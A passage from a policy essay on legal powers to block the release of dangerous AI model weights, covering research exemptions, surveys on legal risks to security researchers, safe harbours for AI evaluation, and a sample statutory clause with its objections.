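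Any comparison with the latest public model has a weakness. Suppose each release makes attacks 10% more effective than the one before, and the law ignores increases that small. After eight releases, attacks would be more than twice as effective:

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

A fixed baseline, such as the models available on a certain date, would solve that problem. But officials could then block an American release after a foreign company had posted an equally capable model, which would achieve little. The current baseline is better for an emergency order, because the order should prevent harm that would not happen anyway.

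### Choosing who decides, and for how long

**The mental element.** The law could punish anyone who recklessly releases a catastrophically dangerous model, which would deter careless developers even if officials never heard about the release. But researchers would then have to guess what a jury might consider reckless. The law could instead punish only people who knowingly disobey an order about a particular model. Nobody would then go to prison for misjudging a risk, but a developer who posted the weights before officials acted would escape punishment.

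A government department could decide fastest what to restrict, and it has access to secret intelligence. An independent expert agency would understand the tests better, and a judge is less likely to have a stake in the result. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to a review run by intelligence officials and shaped by the companies under review. She also points out that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, so an agency might struggle to find experts without ties to the industry. The best arrangement is probably for a department to present the evidence and a judge to decide, with help from an expert neither side chose.

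**Time limits.** A long order gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it can make a harmless model worthless. Federal court rules normally limit an emergency order issued without notice to the other side to 14 days, with one extension of the same length. Legislators could use 14 days for the first order and allow a longer one after a hearing. The law itself could expire after a few years, so that Congress has to review how officials have used it.

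### What existing research exemptions protect

Under section 8 of the UK's *Export Control Act 2002*, ministers may not make export controls that restrict "the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research", or people's freedom to make information generally available to the public, unless the interference is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)". The section protects publication whatever the author's purpose, so it is a good model for releases B and C. Its main weakness is that the minister who wants the control also decides whether it is necessary, and does so when creating the control, not when a particular researcher wants to publish.

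British export rules also contain a basic-research exemption like the one Ron Fouchier claimed for his bird-flu paper. *Export controls applying to academic research*, a government guide, limits it to work done "solely" to gain new knowledge, while Imperial College London gives its researchers a more generous definition that uses "principally" instead. According to the University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control*, neither this exemption nor the one for public information applies where there are controls on assisting with weapons of mass destruction. Imperial also warns researchers that publishing controlled technology to get around the controls may be a crime. These limits close loopholes, but they make the exemptions least dependable for research on the most dangerous subjects.

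In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Under its definition, quoted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that such reforms have led many people to underestimate the legal risks that remain.

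*Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as countries whose legislation protects such research. These laws mainly concern access to other people's computers, so they would help someone testing a hosted model more than someone publishing weights.

### Evidence that legal risk deters research

The most detailed numbers come from *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, a 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues. They invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and received 110 usable responses. About 49% of respondents had feared legal action over their work, and 53% of those, roughly a quarter of all respondents, had changed or abandoned a project as a result. One respondent had kept quiet about a flaw for a decade. Although 22% had received a legal threat, only two people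 had been defendants in court.

The same researchers also had four security experts ask 75 companies for permission to test their products. In the 53 cases they analysed, companies said yes to 13 of 33 requests from academics but only 2 of 20 from independent researchers. An exemption that depends on a company's consent would therefore help university groups much more than independent evaluators.

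A newer survey of 112 security researchers and journalists, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), found more mixed results. Of those who had received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work. Yet 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work, though some of them feared criminals rather than legal action. Respondents to both surveys were self-selected, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented.

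*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews about 130 projects and incidents with 36 British and American researchers who had faced legal risks and 8 professionals who support them. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some researchers "stockpile" flaws they are afraid to disclose. A stranger offered one researcher a large sum for their stockpile, which the researcher says they did not sell. Interviewees were also unsure whether protections based on informal decisions or non-binding guidance would last.

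These studies show that legal risk deters some useful security research, but they do not measure how much, and they do not cover AI safety. The evidence on AI is thinner. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Participants described delaying studies, sharing findings only with close contacts and choosing less sensitive topics.

### Safe harbours for AI evaluation

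A safe harbour protects people who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to offer two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical one, it would agree not to suspend their accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could decide who qualifies, so that a company could not exclude its critics. A related Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

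In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else sues. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. In its guidance, HackerOne says a company should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards.

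These promises would help the evaluator in release B to test a hosted model, but they cannot bind a prosecutor or the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for research on generative AI. A statute would be more dependable than company promises, though a law on emergency orders would still need its own protection for publishing the results.

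### A sample clause

The clause below is for an American statute. The figures for casualties and damage come from Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it.

1. At the request of the Secretary of Commerce, a federal judge may order a named person not to release the weights of a named model if there is clear and convincing evidence that:
   - the release would create a substantial, near-term risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage;
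   - weights that the public can already download do not create substantially the same risk; and
   - no milder measure would be enough.
2. The judge may issue a first order without a hearing for up to 14 days. After a hearing, the judge may issue an order for up to 90 days, and may renew it only if fresh evidence shows that the conditions still apply.
3. A person commits an offence by knowingly violating an order that names them.
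4. No order may restrict a paper, test result, test task, method or source code. This paragraph does not protect weights published in another form.
5. Giving weights to a named tester who agrees to keep them secure is not a release.
6. No official may use another power to stop a release because of the risk described in paragraph 1.

"Clear and convincing" is a standard of proof between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The last sentence of paragraph 4 stops a developer from printing the weights as an appendix to a paper.

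**Release A.** A judge could stop the release for two months if the model can shut down a type of power-grid controller, no public model can do the same, and utilities need that long to repair it. A high score on a simulated, undefended network would not justify an order. "Substantial risk" would be too low a standard, however, if a court decided that weights are speech and applied Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case.

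The clause also works only if officials learn about the model before the upload. Congress could require developers above a computing threshold to give two weeks' notice, but this would also delay many harmless releases.

**Release B.** The evaluator can publish its success rates and tasks, and receive weights for testing before release. Paragraph 4 protects even a task that contains a working attack, as long as the attack is in source code. Some legislators will think this goes too far, but other criminal laws would still apply if the evaluator deliberately helped an attacker.

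**Release C.** The power does not cover the paper, the code or the list of dangerous topics. It does cover the altered weights, but officials would need evidence that people could restore the dangerous knowledge and that the restored model would be more dangerous than existing public models. Officials would rarely have that evidence if the group started from a model that anyone can download.

### The loophole objection

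Critics who want a tougher law would say paragraph 4 exempts the most important information. Safety and capability research overlap, because an evaluator who finds a better way to draw out a model's hacking skills has also shown attackers how to do it. A company forbidden to post its weights could publish the complete training method instead, and a well-funded group could use it to rebuild the model. The British superintelligence bill avoids this problem by allowing no research defence.

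The clause gives nobody a reason to disguise capability work as safety research, because the exemption depends on what someone publishes, not on why. An exemption for "good-faith" research would be easier to abuse and would require courts to judge researchers' motives. Rebuilding a leading model also takes far more money, computing power and skill than downloading one. Still, the objection is partly right, because a published method could eventually cause the same harm as the weights, and the clause would allow its publication. Closing that gap would mean censoring research, and such a restriction would have little chance of surviving in an American court.

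### The abuse objection

Opponents of any such power would reply that officials will stretch it, as critics say the Commerce Department stretched its export powers in June 2026. A company that depends on officials' goodwill may also accept private conditions instead of going to court. Researchers are vulnerable to informal pressure too. Pisaniello and colleagues report that an interviewee in Park and Thomas's study described a university that closed entire research programmes and laid off researchers under political pressure.

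The sample clause cannot prevent private threats. Congress could make them harder to hide by requiring officials to publish every order and every agreement with a developer about a release, with only the dangerous details removed. But officials would still have power without a new law, because they can already use export controls without a judge's approval. Paragraph 6 is therefore the most important protection against abuse. If Congress removed it to get the bill passed, officials would gain another power over publishers and could still choose the one with the weakest safeguards.
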